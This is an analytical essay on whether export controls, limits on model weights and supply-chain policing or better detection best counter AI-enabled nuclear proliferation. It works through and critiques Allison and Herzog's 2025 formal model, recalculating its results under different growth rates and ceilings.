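# Restricting inputs or improving detection: how export controls, model-weight governance and supply-chain policing compare as answers to AI-enabled proliferation

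## Two ways to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and what AI changes

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to countries that do not have them. Nine states have them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog 2025) counts roughly ten more that know how to produce the necessary material from start to finish but have not built a weapon. Governments that want the number to stay at nine can try to keep the means of making a weapon out of reach or catch anyone making one in secret. They have done both for decades.

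Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates the choice because it may help both proliferators and those trying to stop them. A government short of weapons scientists might get some of their expertise from AI, and an analyst looking for hidden factories might use it to examine far more satellite images. Allison and Herzog, two scholars of nuclear policy, built a formal model of this contest and concluded that restriction is the better strategy than detection once the technology that helps proliferators improves fast enough.

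### What a weapons programme needs

A nuclear weapons programme mainly needs fissile material (material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), equipment to produce and work it, skilled people and a design. Acquiring enough fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, is the most significant technical barrier, according to *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), an interview study by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Uranium is common, but only about 0.7 per cent of it is the isotope that a uranium weapon requires, and separating that isotope from the rest (enrichment) takes a specialised plant. Plutonium comes from used reactor fuel, and extracting it (reprocessing) also takes a specialised plant.

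Enrichment and reprocessing plants tend to give a nuclear programme away, because they release detectable traces or need large, visible installations. The last stage, turning the material into a weapon, can go on in small laboratories or scattered sites, so inspectors and intelligence services have watched the material more closely than the weapon. A technology that let producers use smaller plants and leave fewer traces would therefore make a weapon both easier to build and harder to detect. This has already happened to some extent. Shaw and colleagues note that better enrichment methods have lowered the cost and energy required, leaving fewer signs for an outsider to pick up. Secret plants are also harder to find because they can be far smaller than commercial ones, since a large power reactor uses many times more enrichment work in a year than a single weapon takes.

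Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between states that hedge (they build up civilian capability and put off the decision to make a weapon), states that pursue one in secret, and states that sprint for one openly. Better detection mostly affects the states that rely on secrecy, though it may also persuade a hedging state to go no further.

The responses fall into three groups. *Restriction* means slowing proliferation by denying materials, equipment, computing power or knowledge. *Detection* means raising the chance of finding a secret weapons programme, through measures such as inspections, satellites, sampling and intelligence. *Demand-side measures* reduce a state's desire for nuclear weapons, for example through a security guarantee from an ally.

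The distinction between restriction and demand reflects an old argument. In *Nuclear Trade Controls*, McGoldrick describes two schools and sees merit in both. One focuses on motives (security fears, domestic politics, prestige) and favours assurances and norms, while the other focuses on technical capability and favours denying know-how and equipment. Although their model is about technology, Allison and Herzog regard security concerns and geopolitical tension as the strongest driver of nuclear ambitions. This is a reason to consider demand-side measures even when comparing restriction with detection.

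### The treaty and the inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970. States that join it without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and they accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors visit declared sites, review operating records, take samples, and install cameras and seals. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals.

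Most of that work concerns places that governments have declared. The discovery in 1991 of a large secret programme in Iraq, which safeguards had mostly missed, showed the weakness of relying on declarations. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in the states that accept it. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 182 had comprehensive agreements and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol. For 75 of the 137, the agency concluded that *all* nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For another 61 it could vouch only for declared material, a much weaker assurance because it doesn't cover secret plants. Coverage is still growing slowly. At the end of June 2025 the IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force, including a few whose basic safeguards agreements are narrower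 than the comprehensive kind.

The treaty's politics are working less well than its inspections. Its members hold periodic review conferences, and Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) reports that the one in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also each broken down over a single regional issue. According to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), the 2026 conference also failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. For now, any new rules on that connection will probably have to come from national governments, groups of supplier countries or the AI companies.

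### The supplier groups and how a licence works

The NPT contains an export control. Article III.2 forbids members to supply fissile material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. The treaty does not define such equipment, so fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. The group still exists as the Zangger Committee (2026), which told the latest review conference that it has 39 members. It maintains a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers IAEA safeguards. When members sell listed items to a country outside the treaty, they require safeguards on what they supply, a promise that no material will be used for weapons, and the same conditions on any re-export.

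The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) formed after India's 1974 test of a nuclear device made with help that Canada and the United States had given for peaceful purposes. It now has 48 participating governments, including China, Russia and the United States. The NSG describes itself as a voluntary association that decides by consensus and has no underlying treaty, secretariat or general budget. Its Trigger List covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Its Dual-Use List, added in 1992, covers items with both civilian and weapons uses, including industrial equipment, materials, and isotope-separation components that are not on the Trigger List.

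Each government, not the NSG itself, approves or refuses exports under its own law. A firm that wants to sell a precision machine tool abroad checks it against its national control list and, if it is listed, applies for a licence. Officials consider the buyer, the stated use and the risk that the tool will end up somewhere else, and then grant or refuse the licence. If they refuse, they notify the other NSG governments, which have agreed not to approve the same sale without consulting them first. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy. Without it, a buyer who was refused could order the tool from a firm in another NSG country.

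For Trigger List items, the importing government must also give formal assurances about peaceful use, physical protection and resale. An item on neither list may still need a licence under a 2004 "catch-all" rule if it is or may be intended for use in connection with a nuclear explosive. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles nuclear equipment and material, the Department of Energy handles nuclear technology and assistance, and the Department of Commerce handles dual-use goods, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

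Export controls depend on officials knowing who the buyer is. McGoldrick's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* (around 2010) describes how Iran and others got round the rules with false end-use statements, dummy companies and purchases through countries with weak controls. It also points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group has no mechanism for punishing or expelling a government that breaks its guidelines.

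### How AI might help each side

Allison and Herzog sort the relevant inventions into *proliferation-enabling technology*, which makes a weapons programme easier to carry out or hide, and *detection technology*, which makes it easier to find. AI belongs in both groups.

The main worry about AI as an enabling technology is that it could stand in for scarce experts. Much of engineering rests on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A country without experienced staff has had to build this knowledge slowly or hire experts from elsewhere. Allison and Herzog expect language models trained on open scientific literature and technical manuals to lower this barrier. This can happen without any developer intending it, because companies train general models to be good at mathematics, coding and science, which customers will pay for, and some of that ability carries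 over to weapons problems.

Design and simulation are also a concern, because computers increasingly do work that once occupied large teams or required tests that outsiders might notice. AI might also help a purchasing agent find suppliers. Combined with 3D printing, it might let a programme make some parts domestically that it would otherwise have to import, so export licensing would not apply to them.

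Experts disagree about how much this would matter in practice. Several of the 32 experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed had serious concerns about AI and advanced manufacturing making secret enrichment easier, but they also stressed how difficult it is to create and maintain a weapons enterprise. These are informed opinions rather than measurements. Montgomery argues that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they often did with hardware in the past. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who know how to use it. They point to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of a military drone force. I don't think this analogy is strong evidence on its own, because hobbyists can learn by crashing cheap drones, and nobody can practise that freely with enriched uranium.

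AI can help with detection because there is plenty of evidence and few people to look through it. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the Earth daily, and software can flag changes for an analyst to examine. The organisation preparing to verify the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to tell earthquakes from explosions in its sensor data. In 2019 and 2020, NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group that investigates illicit networks, applied machine learning to more than four million trade records and found 50 new leads. Automated preparation of the data identified twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual work had. Someone still has to investigate each lead to find out whether it points to proliferation.

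Proliferators can respond by disguising what the sensors are designed to detect. Allison and Herzog also describe promising inspection tools that sit unused for years because of sovereignty concerns, commercial secrecy, validation rules or bureaucratic inertia. A secret programme that wants to use a commercial model faces fewer of these delays than inspectors do.

### Three instruments and two meanings of "proliferation"

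If AI helps proliferators more than it helps inspectors, governments might try to restrict the AI as well as the nuclear goods. Allison and Herzog name three instruments for this.

*Export controls* require a government licence before listed goods or know-how leave the country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules cover nuclear exports. For AI, the obvious things to control are the advanced chips that companies use to train and run large models.

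*Limits on model weights* restrict access to the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. The limits may include guarding the weights against theft, licensing their export, or not publishing them. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, nobody can recall it. Allison and Herzog want the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, to cover open-weight models that someone could adapt for proliferation.

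*Supply-chain policing* means finding out who is really buying controlled goods and stopping sales that break the rules. It enforces restriction but also helps detection, because a suspicious order is a clue to what the buyer is building. For this reason, McGoldrick urged NSG governments to tell the IAEA about refused exports and procurement attempts.

AI does not fit easily into the older scheme. When NSG governments consider adding a dual-use item to their list, they ask whether proliferators have sought it, whether control is feasible and useful, how many suppliers there are, and how large the civilian market is. By these criteria, a specialised valve can be a good candidate for control, a general-purpose chip with a huge civilian market is a weaker one, and a file that anyone can copy is weaker still.

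The word "proliferation" can also mean two different things. It can mean the spread of nuclear weapons, perhaps with AI's help, but in writing about AI policy it often means the spread of AI capability itself to more countries, companies and individuals. Controls on chips and model weights act directly on the spread of AI capability. They affect the spread of nuclear weapons only indirectly, and only if three conditions hold. The controls must keep a capable model away from the government in question. That government must have no adequate substitute, such as an older model it has already downloaded or its own engineers. It must also have needed the model's help, which is doubtful if its real problem is fissile material. A licence requirement on enrichment equipment does not depend on these conditions. So even good evidence that chip controls have slowed a country's AI industry would not yet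 be evidence that they have made a secret weapons programme less likely.

Export controls and inspectors both already exist, so the choice is about what to add. New detectors take capital and have to be purpose-built. Tighter restriction takes agreement among governments with competing commercial interests, which can be slow to reach. By McGoldrick's account, four years of debate in the NSG over stricter terms for enrichment and reprocessing exports had produced only a draft by 2008. The question is whether the next unit of money or political effort would lower the risk of an undetected weapons programme more by restricting what a proliferator can get or by improving the means of finding the programme.

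## A formal model of the race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog published their model in the journal *Risk Analysis* in September 2025. They give proliferators and detectors a score each, turn the difference between the scores into a chance of catching a secret weapons programme, and add up how many programmes would escape notice over ten years. By changing how fast the scores rise, they can compare a decade of slow AI progress with one of very fast progress and see how much improving detection would help in each.

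Many of the model's inputs are openly presented as educated guesses. The text beside the browser simulation, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (2025), describes the model as "a conceptual framework, not a forecast". The results are therefore mainly useful for comparing scenarios. If one scenario gives 0.40 undetected programmes and another gives 0.17, the first is riskier under the model's assumptions, but neither number is an estimate of how many secret programmes the world will see.

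### Two scores and the gap between them

The score P(t) stands for proliferation-enabling technology and D(t) for detection technology, where t is the number of years since 2025. Neither score has a unit. The difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index (RAI):

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

A positive index favours the proliferator and a negative one favours the detector. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30.

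Companies improve AI continuously because customers pay for it, so P rises smoothly in the model. D stays flat for years and then jumps, because governments have mostly improved detection in bursts, after something alarmed them. The United States built the CORONA spy satellites out of Cold War anxiety, for example, and the exposure of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network prompted new ways of combining trade and shipping data.

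P follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped path that climbs quickly at first and then levels off:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here g is the annual growth rate, and the 5 makes the curve start at 20. The 120 is the ceiling, which stands for limits that better software cannot remove, such as how much material a plant can process. P can double fewer than three times between 20 and 120. A higher g means that P approaches the ceiling faster, but the ceiling stays the same.

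### From the gap to a count of undetected attempts

The chance of detecting a secret programme depends on the index:

Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(κ·RAI))

The 0.10 means that a programme always has at least a 10 per cent chance of being found, however good the hiding gets, because defectors and lucky breaks never go away entirely. The letter κ (kappa) sets how sharply the chance falls as proliferators gain ground, and with today's detectors it is 0.4. At that setting, detectors catch about 89 per cent of programmes when they are five points ahead, 55 per cent when the scores are level, and 21 per cent when they are five points behind. Nearly all of the change happens within a narrow band around zero, so the chance of being found drops steeply as P overtakes D.

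(A simpler formula earlier in the article has a sign reversed. Taken literally, it would make detection better as proliferators pulled ahead. The formula above is the article's Equation 5, which has the sign the right way round.)

States begin secret attempts at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years across the whole world. Multiplying that rate by the chance of escaping detection, and adding up the result over the decade, gives the expected number of undetected attempts:

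R(10) = ∫ 0.05 × (1 − chance of detection) dt, from t = 0 to t = 10

With a constant attempt rate, R(10) cannot exceed 0.45, because even the weakest detection catches a tenth of the 0.5 attempts expected in ten years. Allison and Herzog treat attempts as independent random events and use the formula 1 − e^(−R(10)) to convert R(10) into the probability of at least one undetected attempt. An R(10) of 0.40 gives a probability of 33 per cent.

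As a simplification, the model gives each attempt a single test, based on the balance of technology when the attempt begins. A real programme takes years, and detectors get repeated chances to find it, perhaps with better equipment than they had at the start.

### Three growth rates and two detector paths

Allison and Herzog run the model at three growth rates:

- In the slow case (g = 0.23, which they call "Limited AI"), enabling technology doubles about every three years. AI models level off at roughly the ability of a capable graduate student, though they spread widely.
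- In the middle case (g = 0.33, "Disruptive AI"), the doubling time is 25 months. Each new generation of models brings noticeable gains in coding, simulation and design, but the gains shrink as developers run out of training data.
- In the fast case (g = 1.19, "Transformative AI"), the doubling time is seven months. AI systems help to build their successors, automated experiments supply new training data, and enabling technology gets close to its ceiling by about year three.

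These doubling times describe the curve before the ceiling begins to slow it.

Detection follows one of two paths. On the ordinary path, D gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, ending at 59. The authors compare these gains to two real advances, swabbing surfaces for traces of nuclear material and routinely using high-resolution satellite images.

The alternative is a large detection programme, which they call a "moonshot". It might include AI-enhanced monitoring, heat-detecting satellites and a worldwide network of particle sensors. D then gains 12 points in year 1, 10 in year 3 and 10 in year 6, ending at 82. Each of these three upgrades is at least twice as big as either of the ordinary ones, and the first has to be working within a year. Combining data from different sensors more effectively also raises κ to 0.6.

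### The slow case worked through

At g = 0.23, P reaches 34 after three years. The first ordinary upgrade has just lifted D to 55, so detectors are still 21 points ahead. P then catches up with 55 when

t = ln(5 / (120/55 − 1)) / 0.23 = 6.27 years

(The article prints the fraction inside the logarithm upside down, but its answer of 6.27 is right.) The second upgrade arrives in year 7 and raises D to 59, but P is at 60 by then, so the detectors are still just behind. At the end of the decade P is about 80 and proliferators lead by 21 points.

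Almost none of the risk comes from the first five years, when detectors catch practically everything. The risk builds up around the crossing, and by about year 8 detection is close to its floor. Each year after that adds about 0.045 undetected attempts (an attempt rate of 0.05 times a 90 per cent chance of escape). The published total is R(10) = 0.17, or a 16 per cent chance of at least one undetected attempt. Integrating the formula by hand gives an R(10) closer to 0.16, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

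With the large detection programme, D rises to 62, then 72, then 82, and P is still two points below D at the end of year ten. R(10) falls by 98 per cent, to 0.003.

In this scenario, P is still rising at the end of the decade, and the same equation puts the crossing at about 10.3 years, four months after the count stops, although Allison and Herzog describe it as never happening. The programme therefore delays the crossing by roughly four years. That is a large benefit, but part of the 98 per cent is due to the choice of a ten-year period.

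### More attempts once hiding looks safe

So far the number of attempts has stayed the same whatever the state of detection. That is probably unrealistic, because a government that expects to get caught has a good reason not to start. Allison and Herzog therefore run a second version in which more states try once hiding looks safe. They call this opportunism:

Attempts per year = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.1(RAI − 40)))]

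The rate stays near 0.05 a year when detectors are well ahead, because the extra term is close to zero. It is two and a half times as high when proliferators lead by 40 points, and approaches four times as high, or 0.20 a year, when their lead is very large. The fourfold limit represents two or three additional states that detection had previously deterred. According to the article, the rate doubles at a lead of about 45 points, but the formula gives about 33.

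The authors centre the term on 40 because they think governments cannot judge small changes in the balance. A government would want an unmistakable advantage before betting on secrecy.

### Results

Allison and Herzog published the R(10) figures below. The crossing years for the middle and fast cases, and for the slow case with the large programme, follow from their equations.

| Growth case | Large detection programme? | Year proliferators pull ahead | R(10), constant attempt rate | R(10), with opportunism |
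|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (g = 0.23) | No | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Slow (g = 0.23) | Yes | 10.3 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Middle (g = 0.33) | No | 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Middle (g = 0.33) | Yes | 7.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Fast (g = 1.19) | No | 1.1 | 0.40 | 1.44 |
| Fast (g = 1.19) | Yes | 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

If the attempt rate is constant, R(10) depends almost entirely on the crossing year. Each year after the crossing adds about 0.045 to R(10), so the value of better detectors depends on how many years they delay the crossing. In the middle case, the large programme delays it by nearly three years and halves the risk.

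In the fast case it gains about four months. P has already passed 60 five months after the programme's first upgrade, and it is above 100 by the time the second arrives. Since D never exceeds 82 and P ends up near 120, detectors never regain the lead during the decade. R(10) falls only from 0.40 to 0.39.

Opportunism makes no visible difference to R(10) in the slow case, where the proliferators' lead stays small. In the middle case it raises R(10) from 0.26 to 0.36, and the large programme removes that increase. In the fast case it raises R(10) from 0.40 to 1.44, which means a 76 per cent chance of at least one undetected attempt. The large programme lowers R(10) to 0.90 and the chance to 59 per cent.

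That last reduction comes almost entirely from deterrence. The programme catches few extra attempts in the fast case, as the constant-rate column shows, but it holds the proliferators' final lead to 38 points instead of 61, so fewer states try. It also prevents 0.54 undetected attempts, more than in any other row of the table. The remaining risk is still far higher than Allison and Herzog consider acceptable.

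### Where the numbers come from

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | P = 20, D = 50 | Judgement that detectors are well ahead today |
| Ceiling on P | 120 | Judgement; a stand-in for limits of material and physics |
| Growth rate g | 0.23, 0.33, 1.19 | Patent counts; the pace of chips and model releases; a reported seven-month doubling |
| Ordinary detector upgrades | +5, +4 | Analogy with swipe sampling and satellite images |
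| Large detection programme | +12, +10, +10; κ = 0.6 | Judgement |
| Sharpness κ, ordinary detectors | 0.4 | An IAEA target of 90 per cent detection |
| Detection floor | 0.10 | Judgement; "arguably pessimistic", in the authors' words |
| Attempt rate | 0.05 a year | Ten capable states at 0.5 per cent each |
| Opportunism | Up to four times the usual rate, centred on a lead of 40 | Judgement; "plausibility rather than precedent" |

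The attempt rate has some historical support, since Allison and Herzog get a similar figure by counting the secret programmes that came to light after 1991. If the rate is constant, raising it by a fifth raises every R(10) by a fifth and leaves the ranking of the scenarios unchanged.

The link between κ and the 90 per cent target is weaker than it looks. The IAEA uses that figure to plan its checks on nuclear material accounts, which is a narrower task than finding a hidden plant. In the model, detection is at 90 per cent only when detectors lead by about five points. They start the decade with a lead of 30 points, which gives a secret programme roughly one chance in 180,000 of escaping.

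The growth rates deserve the most attention because the policy conclusion depends on them. The slow rate matches the European Patent Office's *Patent filings in 3D printing grew eight times faster than average* (2023), which reports that international filings for 3D-printing inventions grew by 26.3 per cent a year between 2013 and 2020, doubling about every three years. This figure counts inventions, many of them in medicine and transport, and doesn't measure how much easier it became to make a centrifuge part.

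For the middle rate, Allison and Herzog cite Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They also cite the 25 months between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4 (March 2023) and o3 (April 2025). That interval is a doubling time only if o3 was twice as capable as GPT-4 in the relevant sense, and they offer no measurement of that.

They attribute the fast rate to "Ray's Law". The name seems to come from *Ray's Law* (2025), a blog post by the technology consultancy Constellation Research, which asserts that AI capabilities double every seven months but provides no data.

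*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, provides better evidence for a seven-month doubling. It measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human expert. Across 11 leading models released between 2019 and 2025, this length doubled about every seven months.

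More recent progress has been faster. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In the model, that would give a g of about 2.8, more than twice the value in the fast case, which was presented as the upper bound of current uncertainty.

Entering this rate directly would be a mistake, though, because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks. At one doubling every 89 days, the length of task that models can handle grows about seventeenfold in a year, while P can rise only sixfold in total. If P tracked software ability, it would already be close to its ceiling. Much of a weapons programme consists of getting fissile material and making equipment work, so P presumably rises much more slowly than coding ability, though nobody has measured how much more slowly. There is good evidence that AI is improving at the fast rate, but little evidence that proliferation-enabling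 technology as a whole is doing so.

### Which assumptions matter most

Allison and Herzog vary six inputs one at a time to see how R(10) responds. They conclude that opportunism and the detection floor matter most. Increasing the opportunism boost from 1 to 5 (the standard value is 3) more than doubles R(10). Lowering the detection floor from 25 per cent to 5 per cent raises R(10) by about a quarter. They report that the sharpness of the detection and opportunism curves has very little effect.

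The result for opportunism is convincing in the fast case, where proliferators have a large lead for most of the decade. It is harder to reconcile with the slow case, where the main results show no effect from opportunism.

The article's ranking of the floor doesn't fit its own numbers. Changing the ceiling on P, or the lead at which opportunism sets in, moves R(10) by about 40 per cent over the ranges tested. The article calls these effects second-order, yet they are larger than the quarter it reports for the floor. It also says that raising the floor from 10 to 15 per cent halves R(10) in the fast case. But R(10) is proportional to one minus the floor, so going from 0.90 to 0.85 lowers it by about 6 per cent. If the attempt rate stays the same, a higher floor is a useful but fairly weak improvement.

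In the main runs, detection is close to a coin toss when the two sides' scores are level. Allison and Herzog also plot a version in which detection stays nearly perfect until proliferators lead by about 50 points. Detection is still not guaranteed in the fast case, where the lead exceeds 50. In the slow and middle cases, however, the lead on the ordinary detector path reaches only about 21 and 42 points, so most of the risk in those rows would disappear. Allison and Herzog say that finding the true historical value would be valuable research. Until someone does, the risk in the slower scenarios results largely from their assumption about detection at level scores.

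Varying one input at a time also leaves some important possibilities untested. The lowest ceiling on hiding tested was 100, well above the 82 that detectors reach under the large programme. The tests therefore don't cover a world where physical limits keep hiding within the detectors' reach, and the fast case would look quite different there.

They also publish a set of "elasticities" and cite them as evidence for their policy conclusion. These are supposed to show how strongly risk responds to a one-point change in the index, but each is only the proportional difference between a scenario's R(10) and the middle case's 0.26. The fast case gets 0.543, for example, because its R(10) is about 54 per cent higher. The elasticities therefore repeat the main results and add no separate support for the conclusion.

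### What the authors recommend

Allison and Herzog conclude that the best policy depends on g, the growth rate of the enabling technology. If growth is moderate, a large, early investment in detection can contain the risk. Once g exceeds about 1 per year, they argue, governments gain more from export controls, limits on model weights, supply-chain policing or efforts to reduce demand for nuclear weapons than from spending more on detectors.

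The figure of 1 is approximate, because the main scenarios jump from 0.33 to 1.19 and the published results don't locate the point at which detection stops being worthwhile. None of the scenarios simulates a restriction or compares its cost with that of detectors. In the fast-rate runs, this particular detection programme comes too late and ends at too low a level.

Timing is central to their advice on detection. They find that when growth is steep, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size does. In the fast case, for example, P is at about 105 by year three, so an upgrade of 5 or even 10 points makes little difference if it arrives then.

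They therefore propose a Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative to bring together governments and their intelligence services, the IAEA, the organisation preparing to verify the nuclear test ban, and technology companies. It would offer prizes and grants for AI inspection tools, build prototype sensors and find ways to deploy promising ones without the usual delays. Specialists would also look for new routes to a bomb as a proliferator might, and their findings would guide rapid upgrades. Separately, the IAEA could regularly review whether to adopt newer methods, such as wide-area environmental sampling, and volunteer states could try them first.

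They are less specific about restriction. Besides extending export controls to some open-weight models, they suggest watermarking AI outputs and building manufacturing machines so that inspectors can audit their use. To reduce demand, they mention security assurances for particular states and shared international fuel services, which would give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants.

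The authors also stress how much politics the model leaves out. It reduces alliances, regional rivalries and domestic pressure to a single attempt rate. Real decisions to seek a weapon are also not independent, since one state's programme can frighten its neighbour into starting another. They suggest that later work put the technology race into models in which states respond to each other. They also exclude AI systems that pursue their own goals, and treat even very advanced AI as a tool used by humans.

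## What restriction can buy in theory

Allison and Herzog base their case for restriction on the poor results of one detection programme, and do not simulate a restriction or its cost. The strength of their claim varies. They write in one passage that restrictions "may be the only viable paths" to containing the risk, and in another only that restrictions offer "greater payoffs than detector investments".

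The equations do allow a partial test of restriction, because a restriction could change two of the inputs. A control that slows the spread of technology lowers the growth rate g. A control on something that software cannot replace, such as fissile material or the equipment to make it, lowers the ceiling on P, the proliferators' score. The figures in the next two subsections are new calculations from the published formulas, not results from the article. They hold the number of secret attempts constant and leave out opportunism (the extra attempts that a wide lead for proliferators would encourage). Unless stated otherwise, they assume that a restriction takes full effect on the first day, which favors restriction.

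### Slower growth

With the standard ceiling of 120, P reaches a level x after this many years:

t = ln(5 / (120/x − 1)) / g

Halving g therefore doubles the time P takes to reach any given level. Each year of delay in overtaking the detectors then lowers R(10), the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, by about 0.045.

A restriction has to beat the large detection programme, which delays the crossing by about four years in the slow case, nearly three in the middle case and four months in the fast case. The slow-case result depends on the ten-year cut-off. Over fifteen years with no further upgrades, the expected number of undetected attempts would be about 0.39 with ordinary detectors and 0.21 with the programme, so the programme's benefit would shrink from 98 to 46 per cent.

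To match the programme's R(10) with ordinary detectors, a government would have to cut g by about 40 per cent in the slow case, 36 per cent in the middle case (from 0.33 to about 0.21) and 23 per cent in the fast case. The required cut is smaller when growth is faster, which supports Allison and Herzog up to a point. But a small cut is enough in the fast case only because the programme achieves little there. Either measure lowers R(10) from 0.40 to about 0.39.

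Larger cuts don't help much either. Cutting growth by 36 per cent in the fast case lengthens the doubling time from seven months to eleven and delays the crossing by seven months, but R(10) is still about 0.38. Lowering it to 0.26 takes a cut of about 72 per cent, which in effect turns the fast case into the middle one, and lowering it to 0.13 takes about 82 per cent.

Timing matters as much for restriction as for detection. If the 36 per cent cut begins after one year in the fast case, it delays the crossing by only two weeks, because P has already reached 48 and detectors are at 50. If it begins after two years, P is already at 82 and slowing its growth achieves nothing. Delay matters less in the middle case, where starting the cut after one year raises R(10) from 0.13 to about 0.16. Supplier governments have sometimes taken years to agree on new rules, so a restriction designed in response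 to fast growth could easily come too late.

### A lower ceiling

The growth rate determines when P approaches its ceiling, but after that only the gap between the ceiling and the detectors' score matters. Ordinary detectors score 59 at the end of the decade, and the large programme raises that to 82. This table gives R(10) in the fast case, with growth at full speed, for a range of ceilings.

| Ceiling on P | Ordinary detectors | Large detection programme |
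|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 120 (standard) | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 70 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 60 | 0.28 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

Lowering the ceiling 58 per cent from its standard value, to 50, brings R(10) down to 0.03 with no improvement in detection beyond the ordinary upgrades. Cutting growth by the same proportion would leave R(10) at 0.33. Opportunism would hardly change the result for the low ceiling, because proliferators never take the lead and few additional states would be tempted.

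With ordinary detectors, lowering the ceiling from 120 to 80 achieves almost nothing, even though it is a large restriction. Most of the benefit comes between 70 and 50, around the level that ordinary detectors reach. The published sensitivity tests did not show this because they covered only ceilings of 100 and above, where the results in the table barely change.

The row for a ceiling of 70 is the most interesting for policy. The restriction alone leaves R(10) at 0.38 and the detection programme alone leaves it at 0.39, but together they bring it to 0.04. A partial limit on physical inputs can therefore make detection worth funding even under very fast growth. Slower growth combines less well with detection, since the 36 per cent cut and the large programme together still leave R(10) at 0.35.

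Since only the gap matters, a government could also close it with a much larger detection programme. Doubling every upgrade, on the same dates, lowers R(10) in the fast case only to 0.37. Tripling them lowers it to 0.11, because the detectors' score eventually rises above 120. The published result therefore shows that a programme of one particular size fails under fast growth, not that every detection programme must, though there may be no affordable way to build detectors three times as good.

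All of this is very hard to apply because P has no unit, so nobody can say whether tighter control of centrifuge parts would lower the ceiling to 110 or to 50. Present export controls and safeguards are presumably part of why P starts at only 20, and it is unclear how much more a government could do. If the practical choice is between a ceiling of 120 and one of 90, limits on physical inputs do little more than slow growth.

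### Which growth rate applies

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of software task leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. This latest measured rate, like the one from January, is faster than the fast case's seven-month doubling.

If enabling technology as a whole doubled every 3.6 months, g would be about 2.3 and proliferators would pull ahead in under seven months, before the large programme's first upgrade. R(10) would rise only from 0.40 to about 0.43, because it is already close to its maximum of 0.45. The model's results therefore depend little on whether the true doubling time is seven months or 3.6, and much more on whether weapons work gets easier at anything like the speed of AI software.

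The measurement of the software trend seems fairly sound. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a human. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The absolute task lengths were less certain. One plausible kind of error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress at the latest pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger human experts on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

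There is less reason to expect the same trend in weapons work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic. A centrifuge engineer works with faulty parts and incomplete records, and has to wait to find out whether a repair has worked.

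METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels of ability. This matters for the nuclear question because a low starting level gives less protection than it seems to, and much less than a slow trend would. If P started at 2 instead of 20 in the fast case, it would still overtake ordinary detectors after about 3.3 years, and R(10) would be about 0.30.

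### Falling costs and a limited window

Allison and Herzog treat the spread of enabling technology as increasing on its own. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), from the US research institute RAND, instead examines the buyers. Its framework covers dangerous AI capabilities in general, not nuclear weapons specifically.

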